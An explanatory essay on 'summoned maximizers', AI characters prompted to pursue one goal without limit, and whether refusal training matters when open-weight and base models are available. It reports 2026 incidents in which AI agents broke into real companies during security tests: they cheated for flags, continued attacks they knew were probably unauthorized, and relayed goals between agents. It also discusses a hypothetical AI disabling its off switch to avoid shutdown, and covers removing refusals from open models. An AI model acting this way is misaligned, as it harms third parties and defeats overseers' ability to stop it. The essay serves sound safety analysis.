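# Freely available base models and the limits of refusal training against summoned maximizers

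## What are base models, and how do they come to play characters?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train the network on a huge body of books, web pages, code and conversation to produce a base model. Few people use base models directly. Developers usually train them further to answer as a courteous assistant and refuse certain requests, and chatbots use this later version.

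Both kinds of model can produce the words and actions of a character. A user can ask for a ship's doctor, a dead president, or an artificial agent that pursues one goal without limit, known in decision theory as a maximizer. A summoned maximizer is one that a user has deliberately called up. Harm from a summoned maximizer is usually classed as misuse, and the standard response is to train the assistant to refuse. But the refusals come from the later training, and some developers give away models that never had it.

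### Continuing a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it returns a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary. During training, software compares that prediction with the token that came next in the document, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) to make that token more probable. Formally, training minimizes the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole body of text. To generate text, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

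Training to predict text rewards a model for knowing a great deal, but not for doing what anyone asks. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the example of a document that poses 347 × 28 and begins to work it out. To predict the rest, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To predict a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, it needs a working model of what each of them wants and knows.

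Suppose, then, that someone gives a base model this invented opening:

> From the private log of ORRIN, the system that runs the Halvorsen salt works. ORRIN wants one thing, more salt, and no amount has ever been enough for it. Day 212. The board has asked me to stop the pumps for the spring festival. I have decided

The next words are likely to be Orrin's, because narrators in similar stories and logs mostly stay in character. The model therefore gives more probability to a plan to keep the pumps running than to a cheerful agreement to switch them off. Nobody has instructed the model to be Orrin, so it has no instruction to refuse. If the user connects the output to software that carries out commands, Orrin's commands will take effect.

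Giving a base model a direct order can work worse than giving it the start of a text to continue. If the prompt is "Write a log entry by an AI that only wants salt", the model may well produce another writing exercise, because sentences like that often appear in lists of exercises. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten shows GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, bungling a plain command to write a poem about trees. The post also retells the story of a user who asked a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a clever one. The model had the knowledge both times, but only the second prompt made a clever answer the likely continuation.

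### Simulators and personas

The pseudonymous writer Janus, in *Simulators* (2022), turned this observation into a general account. GPT models did not seem to have goals that held across everything they wrote, yet a suitable prompt made them behave in goal-directed ways. Janus distinguished the simulator, which is the model, from the simulacra, which are whatever the model is currently writing about or as. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling stone and a scheming politician but do not have the politician's aims. On this account, Orrin is a simulacrum, and changing the prompt can replace Orrin with a harmless character.

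That distinction is helpful, but it explains less than it may seem to. Knowing that Orrin is a simulacrum is not enough to predict whether the model will play him as competent or as a pantomime villain. The distinction also describes models trained only to predict text, and most models in use have had further training.

Developers call the further training post-training. Even without it, a base model can be prompted to act as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment that did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training makes the effect permanent. The developer feeds in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the weights so that replies people prefer become more probable. Refusal training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. The developer rewards replies that decline and penalizes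 replies that comply, until a refusal is the most likely response. The tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, with no separate filter in front of them.

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model builds openly on work by Janus and others. It holds that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems. In post-training the developer refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users then mostly interact with it. In one experiment relevant to maximizers, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway AI's aim. They find it extremely implausible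 that post-training encouraged that goal. The model had already learned to simulate a maximizer from the writing about AI in its pre-training data.

Post-training adds skills as well as refusals, so someone who downloads a base model to avoid the refusals also goes without those skills. The Chinese developer Z.ai built *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and credits every gain to post-training. On ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

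### Is there anyone behind the characters?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the characters account for all of an AI system's agency, which matters for what a summoned maximizer is. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring the preferred future about. At one extreme, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters much as an operating system runs programs, and every goal belongs to some character. At the other, the network is itself an alien agent, the "shoggoth" of internet jokes, which plays the Assistant but could stop doing so. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple learned mechanism called a router picks which character to run. A router trained to keep users engaged could pursue that end even if no character it chose had any such aim.

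Marks and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether there is an agent behind the Assistant. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote no poem. It continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might, and showed no sign of such an agent. But the Assistant's preferences also appear in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice puzzle and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the puzzle's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1%. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it received the opening of a recipe for anthrax outside any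 chat. Marks and colleagues can fit these results to a shoggoth that shares the Assistant's preferences, or to an operating system in which the Assistant's traits leak into other characters, and they do not claim to know which is right.

The doubt is smaller for base models. Marks and colleagues mention, but set aside, the extreme view that a network trained only on prediction is already an agent making predictions for its own purposes. If Orrin schemes in a base model, the scheming comes from the character that the prompt set up. Agency outside the characters might develop under heavy post-training, since reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) has produced strong goal-directed play at chess and Go in networks that never learned from a human example. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling up post-training will give such agency more opportunity to form.

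### Open and closed weights

What a developer can do about Orrin depends on who holds the weights. Users reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed host runs. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, describes an open-weight model as one that anyone can download and run on their own infrastructure.

The operator of a closed model sees every request, so it can put classifiers in front of the model, watch for patterns across conversations and ban accounts. These deployment safeguards sit outside the weights, and their effects can show up when other companies test the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared its own model with closed rivals on 80 coding tasks, some related to security. According to its *Kimi K3* model card, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and hit a "fallback", apparently a switch to a less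 capable model, on 13 more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered its cybersecurity guard on ten.

A developer that releases open weights has to build in any protections beforehand, by refusal training or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. After that, it can restrict use only through the licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) offers its V4 models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. According to its model card, people who use the service accept its terms of service, while people who download the weights get the MIT licence, which does not restrict what they use the software for. A downloader also controls all the text that goes into the model, and can drop the chat format or write the first words of the reply.

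### What can people actually download?

A person who wants a model that will play Orrin can start with a base model, a post-trained open-weight model with its refusals intact, or a stripped model. A stripped model is a post-trained model whose refusals someone has removed, and other people can then download it ready-made.

The American company Arcee AI has publicly released three versions of a 400-billion-parameter model. The rawest, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, is a snapshot from partway through pre-training, with no instruction data in it. Arcee advertised this because the word "base" is now used loosely. VentureBeat reported that developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases of pre-training, so many base models have already been trained on examples of an assistant at work. Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes its small Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base as "pre-trained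 only", yet had already trained the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. Any recent body of web text also contains chatbot transcripts, including refusals, so a base model may still write refusals even though it has had no refusal training.

For the largest Chinese releases of 2026 the developers' own pages give a mixed answer, as of September.

| Release | Parameters (active per token) | Base version offered? | Hardware mentioned for the post-trained version |
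|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Yes | Four GPUs in a sample command, type not given |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, April | 284 billion (13 billion) | Yes | None |
| Kimi K3, July | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | None mentioned | Eight NVIDIA B300s or AMD MI355Xs, or at least 16 NVIDIA B200s |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | None mentioned | Eight GPUs for the similar-sized GLM-5 |
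| Qwen3.8, August | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | None mentioned | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August | 27 billion | None mentioned | Four GPUs in a sample command |

Among DeepSeek, Moonshot, Qwen and Z.ai, only DeepSeek released base versions alongside the finished models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page published before the launch, listed a single planned download. Qwen labels the big Qwen3.8 "post-trained", and Z.ai's download list for *GLM-5* (2026) and its successors up to GLM-5.2 has no base entry. So the claim that anyone can download a model that was never trained to refuse is true of DeepSeek V4 and Trinity, but for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 the claim has to be about removing refusals. Demand for the base versions also looks low. In May 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts most of these files, showed a count of about 11,400 for V4-Pro-Base and 2.97 million for V4-Pro. The counts are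 unlabeled but appear to be recent downloads.

Anyone who downloads these large models still needs hardware that can run them. They all use mixture of experts, a design in which only a fraction of the parameters works on each token. That saves computation, but the full set normally has to sit in memory. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts Kimi K3's files at 1.56 terabytes. They barely fit on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. DeepSeek's base version would need a machine of about the same class, since it is published mostly at eight bits, or one byte, per parameter and comes to about 1.6 terabytes. DeepSeek stores much of the finished V4-Pro at four bits per parameter. The smaller V4-Flash-Base comes to less than 300 gigabytes by the same arithmetic as the larger base version.

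Few individuals own such a server, but they can rent one, and cloud companies such as Northflank advertise hosting for Kimi K3 by name. The smallest models don't need a server. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls Qwen3.8-27B the most capable model that runs on a consumer machine. Qwen3.8-27B is post-trained, so it comes with whatever refusals Qwen trained into it.

### What makes a character a maximizer

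Orrin's log described an appetite. The exact notion is a rule for choosing actions:

a\* = argmax E[U | a]

Here *a* is any action the agent can take, U assigns a numerical score to each possible outcome, and E[U | a] is the average score the agent expects from taking action *a*, weighted by the probability of each outcome. "Argmax" gives the action with the highest expected score.

Let U be the tonnes of salt produced this month. Stopping the pumps for the festival yields 900 for certain. Running them in defiance of the board yields 1,000, but with a 5% chance that the board shuts the works and Orrin gets nothing, so the expected score is 950. If Orrin first disables the board's off switch, the chance of a shutdown falls to 1% and the expected score rises to 990. A maximizer disables the switch because that option has the highest expected score, even though it bears the board no ill will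 and gains only 90 tonnes over obedience.

If Orrin instead takes the first action it finds with an expected score of at least 800, it is doing what Herbert Simon called satisficing. All three actions meet this threshold, and if Orrin considers the festival first, it stops the pumps and looks no further. The threshold makes the extreme action unnecessary but doesn't forbid it, so Orrin would disable the off switch if it considered that action first.

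An agent with a modest goal may still pursue it without limit. Suppose U is 1 if the works produce at least 800 tonnes and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes U prefers a 99.9% chance of success to a 99% chance, so it will keep counting the salt, guarding the pumps and worrying about the board to gain that extra 0.9%. A satisficer stops because of its rule for choosing actions, which a modest goal does not supply.

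A language model writing Orrin's log samples each token from p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) rather than evaluating the argmax formula above. The log is a prediction of what a maximizer would write, learned largely from stories people told about maximizers. How closely Orrin's choices follow the argmax depends on how well the model can work out what a real maximizer would do, and on whether the text so far makes a competent maximizer more likely than a caricature.

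## Is a maximizer summoned on request a misuse problem or an alignment failure?

The plainest reason for treating a summoned maximizer as misuse is that the dangerous goal came from the user, as when somebody types that a character named Orrin wants salt, so the user is the one to stop.

### The case for calling it misuse

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend. They separate the two because a hostile person and a hostile AI call for different defenses.

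The developer can defend against a hostile person by training the model to refuse, running classifiers over the conversation, limiting dangerous abilities to vetted customers and guarding the weights against theft. Shah and colleagues recommend layering these measures so that one catches what another misses. A user who persuades a hosted model to become Orrin still has to get Orrin's plans past a monitor, and may lose the account afterwards. These measures don't require solving the harder problem of giving a model good values that hold in every situation.

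Better alignment could even make Orrin more dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that anyone planning a long, deliberate crime with an AI needs it to be fairly well aligned with them, or they can't rely on it to carry out the plan. Suppose Orrin's user wants salt no matter how much it harms the neighbors, and Orrin delivers it. He is then aligned with that user, and obeying more closely would make him more useful for causing that harm.

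### The argument from free models

All of this can hold for a hosted model and still leave a would-be summoner with somewhere else to go. Set out as premises, the objection runs:

1. Anyone can download a model that will play the part.
2. Where a downloadable model would refuse, removing its refusals is cheap.
3. These models are capable enough to do harm.
4. People whom a closed model refuses will switch to them.

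Therefore refusal training prevents little.

The argument needs only one of the first two premises. Either a base model that never learned to refuse or a model whose refusal training can be cheaply stripped would be enough. But the same model must also be capable, and only a stripped model starts out with the skills from post-training. The argument may therefore depend more on stripping than readers would expect from the phrase "freely available base models".

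"Little" is a quantity, and a small formula shows what it depends on. Suppose closed models refuse every request for a maximizer. Let *s* be the share of refused people who switch to a free model, counting each person by the harm they would have done. Let *r* be the harm they can do with the free model, as a fraction of what the closed one would have allowed. Refusal then prevents this share of the harm:

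1 − *s* × *r*

In an invented example where *s* and *r* are both 0.9, refusal prevents 19% of the harm. If *s* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.5, it prevents 80%. So someone can accept weak forms of the premises, that some people switch and that free models can do some harm, and still reject the conclusion. It also matters to weight people by the harm they would do, because a hundred bored teenagers who give up after one refusal may account for less harm than one persistent poisoner.

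### Three claims inside the word "misuse"

Even if the argument succeeds, summoned maximizers can still be misuse in some sense. "Misuse" can mean that the user is to blame, that the model's own values are not at fault, or that refusing, monitoring and banning are the right remedy. People who accept one of these claims easily assume the other two.

Someone who summons Orrin to wreck a rival's pumps is equally responsible for the damage whether they rented the model or downloaded it. One might also blame the developer for publishing the weights, since doing so gave up the means of stopping such people. But that is a point about remedies, and it doesn't reduce the summoner's responsibility.

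Publishing a model's weights also doesn't change how the model works. The same weights give the same probabilities for the same text, whoever owns the computer. If a model plays Orrin only because the prompt calls for him, that is as true on a private server as in the developer's data center. Any tendency the model itself may have towards runaway goals was there before the weights were published. A stripped model does have different weights, but a person changed them on purpose, so the change again reflects what a human wanted.

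Monitoring and bans don't reach someone who has downloaded a model's weights. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe it as closer to a shallow gloss, which a tiny amount of further training can overwrite. They consider publishing weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, partly because it puts users in much the same position as designers.

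This is especially awkward for Shah and colleagues, who group risks by the defenses that would help. A summoner with a private server fits the hostile user in their definition of misuse, but most of the defenses they list for misuse are unavailable. One that remains is hardening the targets, for instance by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. The phrase about the developer's wishes is also hard to apply. DeepSeek's licence for V4 doesn't restrict use, so one has to guess what DeepSeek would object to.

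One can consistently hold that summoning a maximizer is misuse and that refusal training will do little about it.

### ChaosGPT

The best-known attempt to summon something like a maximizer dates from April 2023 and used a closed model. A user took Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model choose its own next steps towards a goal, and set it up as "ChaosGPT". According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user gave it the character of a destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI. Its five goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people and become immortal. It could browse the web, read and write files, run code and talk to other GPT agents. The user also switched on "continuous" mode, which lets the program keep going without waiting for approval.

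ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. According to Futurism, its plan included writing an article on the topic. It concluded that it needed more power and should get it by manipulating people, though only by legal means. It then tried to enlist a second agent running on GPT-3.5. That agent replied that it was for peace, and kept refusing when ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT's total effect on the world was two posts to a Twitter account with 19 followers.

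ChaosGPT had open-ended goals, but it showed little sign of comparing actions by how far they would advance those goals. It aimed to destroy humanity yet took care to stay within the law, which is closer to play-acting than to following the argmax formula. It is weak evidence about what a capable model would do in the role.

ChaosGPT is better evidence about remedies. It ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service, so OpenAI could have blocked the requests or closed the account. Refusal training failed when Auto-GPT's set-up cast the model as the villain, but worked when the villain asked the model for help. The program that turned a model into an agent was already free in 2023, and the model was the only part a company controlled. Someone could repeat the experiment with DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base without any company being able to intervene.

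### Break-ins that nobody asked for

Three years later AI models did break into other people's computers, though nobody had asked for a maximizer. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that closed models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In a typical test, the model attacks a practice target to recover a hidden piece of text called a flag.

Some of these cases look like accidents. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini was not supposed to have internet access. It stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors.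 OpenAI's models instead reached the internet on their own, through a previously unknown flaw.

In July, those models broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. The agents were working on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for answers on outside systems and shared their discoveries on a message board they had improvised. Most already had the right flag, by cheating, but thought the grader might also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days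 because of that possibility, much as Orrin recounts his salt, although OpenAI's grader made no such check and they had nothing to gain.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its models. The assessment found biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and reckless pursuit of the task. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents.

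These are at most partial cases of a model turning on its makers, because the testers had asked for hacking of some kind and had removed or reduced the usual safeguards. In Anthropic's incidents, no prompt listed which systems were in bounds. But misconfiguration can't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

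In *Lessons from the hacks*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) says that the models "generally seem aligned", because the agents were trying to help each other as they would human teammates. OpenAI, by contrast, calls their conduct misaligned and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions can be accurate, since the agents helped one another at Hugging Face's expense. But this was misalignment on Shah and colleagues' definition, because some of the agents noted in their private reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and continued anyway.

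ChaosGPT, a weak model with orders to destroy humanity, posted twice on Twitter, while much stronger models that were told to find a flag broke into a company. Ability and access seem to have mattered more than how harmful the goal was, although the comparison spans three years and very different set-ups. Training models to refuse harmful requests wouldn't have prevented the break-ins, because the labs had good reasons for their requests. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that measures models' hacking ability, told ChinaTalk that known security practices, such as better isolation and people watching the runs, would have stopped the break-ins.

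### When the summoner loses control

If models overreach on routine tasks, a maximizer that someone summons on purpose may also go further than that person wanted. Suppose Orrin's user gives him a goal on Monday, along with a bank account and a connection to the pumps. On Friday the user orders him to stop, but Orrin has already disabled the off switch, and he carries on. On Monday he was pursuing a goal his user had supplied, which is misuse if the user meant harm. By Saturday neither his user nor the model's developer wants him to pursue that goal, so it is misalignment, even though his aims and the model's weights haven't changed.

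Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned with someone if its goals match theirs now, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching when theirs change. A maximizer with a fixed goal is statically aligned at best. Its user can keep control only if they never change their mind, or if they asked for a character that also wants to obey later orders, which wouldn't be a pure salt maximizer.

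A summoner could also lose control even if the character doesn't resist. OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent paused over whether to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Similarly, an Orrin that reads messages from strangers might start pursuing a stranger's goals instead of the summoner's.

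The harm may also be something nobody wanted. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) sorts disasters by who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved, the AI, or no one in power. She doubts that these labels help much with specific scenarios. She thinks one likely scenario is an AI that gives some people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources they don't care about. If Orrin drains a lake to get the salt, his user may never have thought about the lake, and harming it isn't Orrin's goal.

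Shah and colleagues accept that many real cases will mix misuse and misalignment, and propose using the defenses against both. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. The advice is sensible for a hosted service, but on a private server the summoner would have to set up the defenses against a misaligned model, such as limiting its access and monitoring it. A summoner who wants a catastrophe has no reason to do this, and one who only wants salt has a reason but may lack the skill.

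### Who would want a maximizer?

Pranksters are the most obvious people to summon a maximizer, and ChaosGPT looks like the work of one. Futurism found the experiment worrying mostly because of the human motives behind it, not because of anything the program achieved. Refusal probably works quite well on people who only want to make a video, since many of them will not rent a server to run a base model instead. Those who do are relying on the model to be as inept as ChaosGPT was.

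Researchers summon maximizers to study them, as Marks and colleagues did when they elicited the paperclip goal from Claude Opus 4. Refusals can hinder this work. Staff at a large developer can test a model with its safeguards off, but an outside researcher may have to use a model with open weights.

Criminals have much less use for an agent that never stops pursuing its goal. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to discover and exploit an unknown software flaw. Several groups had worked together to bypass the two-factor login of one popular system, which is a goal that can be completed. Thieves want money without getting caught, so most would want a tool that stops when told, since an agent that keeps breaking into things after they have the money makes arrest more likely.

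Lambert expects attackers to be able to train "intentionally misaligned" models, meaning models that are easier to use for finding exploits, within three to six months or more. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's terms, such a model would be well aligned with the attacker. Using it this way would be misuse in every sense except that refusal could not remedy it.

Competition can push people who want a tool that stops to give up that requirement. Saxe expects national militaries to adapt open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 for hacking. He points out that many operations now wait for a human to approve each target, and that swarms of agents lose their value if they have to wait too. A commander who would never ask for a maximizer might still remove the approval steps that would have given someone a chance to stop one.

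The lack of a way to stop a summoned maximizer is a drawback for everyone except people who want mass harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible, "if not overwhelmingly likely", that some users will have nefarious purposes. They add that partial control of a very powerful system might be enough for a catastrophe, because a single act could cause it. Someone with that aim doesn't need a working off switch or months of reliable obedience. Such people are also the most likely to switch to a free model after a refusal, so *s* is close to 1 for them. Refusal in closed models then prevents roughly 1 − *r* of the harm they would do, which depends on how far free models fall short of closed ones.

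## What does a model do when it is told to play a maximizer?

The harm someone can do with a summoned maximizer depends partly on how well the model plays the part. A language model writing Orrin's log predicts what Orrin would do next, which may not be the action that would produce the most salt.

### A mixture of characters

A prompt rarely settles exactly who is speaking. The opening of Orrin's log would suit a cold planner, a ranting villain, or the machine in a children's story that learns its lesson by the last page. One can write the model's output as a mixture of these possibilities:

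p(action | context) = Σ p(character | context) × p(action | character, context)

The sum is over every character who might be speaking. The first factor is the probability of that character given the text so far, and the second is the probability that the character would take the action.

Suppose Orrin has the same three options as before, with the same expected yields. In this invented example, the bottom row gives the model's probability for each action.

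| Character | Probability | Disables the off switch (990 tonnes) | Openly defies the board (950) | Stops the pumps (900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold planner | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ranting villain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Machine that learns its lesson | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Mixture | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A real maximizer disables the switch every time, but the model does so in 35% of logs. It more often has Orrin defy the board, because it writes Orrin as a ranting villain. The model's average yield is 954 tonnes, compared with 990 for the maximizer.

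Whatever the model writes becomes part of the context, so the character becomes more consistent as the log grows, though it isn't always the character the user wanted. If Orrin disables the switch, the probability of the planner rises, by Bayes' rule, from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.35, or about 0.69. The chance that he takes the planner's option in the next similar choice is then 61%. But if he happens to stop the pumps for the first festival, the chance that he stops them for the next one rises from 20% to 65%.

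The mixture also excludes actions that none of the characters would think of. Suppose the pumps need a service sometime that month, and the forecast of 1,000 tonnes already allows for it. Servicing them during the festival would please the board and still yield the full 1,000 tonnes. This is the best plan for salt production, but a model that has learned Orrin from stories may rarely write it because it makes a dull story.

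The formula holds mathematically however one divides up the speakers, but it helps with prediction only if models organize their output around characters and their training text affects the probability they assign to each character. Researchers have tested both conditions.

### Where the characters come from

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, removing about 9% of the pre-training data. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up roughly 1% of the data. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

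The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. The misaligned action was always one that would serve many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The model trained on ordinary text chose it 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text 31%. Adding synthetic stories about bad AIs raised the rate to 51%, while adding ones about good AIs cut it to 9%. On scenarios the stories didn't cover, those about good AIs still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about bad AIs made no difference.

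So how a base model predicts an AI will behave depends on what people have written about AIs. Some of the effect outlasted post-training. After all the models received the same assistant training and a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on stories of good AIs. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. The models were small and chose between two ready-made answers, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning.

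The experiment also bears only indirectly on Orrin. Tice and colleagues changed a model's default predictions about how an AI behaves, which apply when the context contains little more than "AI assistant". A user who summons Orrin describes the character explicitly, so those defaults should have much less influence. A model trained on stories about good AIs also still learns about bad ones, because many of those stories show an AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it.

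### How firmly does post-training hold the Assistant in place?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of characters in three post-trained open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and leviathan. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and then found the direction along which those averages differed most.

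In all three models, the main direction ran from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to consultants, analysts and evaluators at the other. The model's default Assistant was almost at the extreme of the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues call this direction the Assistant Axis. The zealot and the hoarder, which together describe Orrin fairly well, were among the roles least like the Assistant in both Gemma and Llama.

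A role prompt moves a model away from the Assistant quite easily. The models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions when they had no role, and to 65% to 89% when the prompt cast them as someone likely to comply, such as an extremist. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards the Assistant's end, the rate fell, mostly because the models gave harmless advice rather than outright refusals. Distance from the Assistant only partly explains the harmful answers, since the demon gives more of them than the angel even though the two are about equally far away.

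Models also drifted from the Assistant character without any role prompt, in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature. They stayed close to it during coding and editing tasks. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character.

They found much the same structure in a base model. The main directions were nearly identical when Gemma's base version processed responses written by the post-trained version. Pushing base models towards the Assistant's end made them continue "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant. This suggests that post-training builds the Assistant out of people the base model could already imitate and leaves the other characters in place, much as in the persona selection model. Post-training raises p(Assistant | context) in the formula, and a role prompt lowers it again.

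A model doesn't become a good planner just by dropping the Assistant persona, though. When the researchers pushed Gemma and Llama to the opposite extreme from the Assistant, both wrote mystical, theatrical prose. The three models studied are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may hold to that persona more firmly.

### Asking for power

Orrin disables his off switch because he can make more salt if nobody can stop him. Someone maximizing paperclips or profit would have the same reason. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to similar steps, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. The InstrumentalEval benchmark tests for such steps with 76 scenarios. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *InstrumentalEval* page, another language model grades the answers for behavior such as self-preservation, power-seeking and strategic deception.

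Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran it on the base, "Instruct" (trained to follow instructions) and "Thinking" (trained to reason at length) versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. He added one of two short endings to each scenario. One told the model to prioritize completing its objective and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and comply if people overrode it. The figures are the shares of usable answers that the grader marked as power-seeking or similar.

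| Qwen3 version | Told to put the objective first | Told to accept overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 66% | 24% |
| 4B Instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4B Thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30B Base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30B Thinking | 73% | 4% |

The post-trained models followed both endings more reliably than the base models, playing the maximizer when told to and dropping the role when told to. They refused the power-seeking version in only 6% to 13% of cases, even though their refusal training was intact. The base models never refused it, but only they produced gibberish, which Hoscilowicz left out of the percentages. On this test, someone who chose a base model to escape refusals would avoid only a few of them and get a model that played the role less reliably.

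The comparison is somewhat unfair to the base models, since adding an order to a prompt is a poor way to steer them. Giving them the opening of a log like Orrin's might have produced more maximizer behavior. InstrumentalEval also grades what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with real tools. It has 76 scenarios, so a gap of a few points means little.

### When training rewards success

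Up to this point the reasoning has treated the model as an imitator. That is accurate for a base model, but reinforcement learning works differently. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Formally, training raises

E[R(action)], with the action drawn from p(action | context)

where R is the score. The score doesn't depend on whether any author would have written that action. If dull plans like servicing the pumps during the festival earn high scores on practice tasks, the model learns to look for them.

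A model with this training can also reason before it acts. It can write out the yields of 900, 950 and 990 tonnes, take into account the service that is due, and continue with whichever plan comes out best in its calculations. The prompt still supplies Orrin's goal, but he may now plan far better than any fictional machine he was modeled on. GLM-5.3's gain in hacking ability over GLM-5.2 suggests that post-training can add a lot of this kind of skill.

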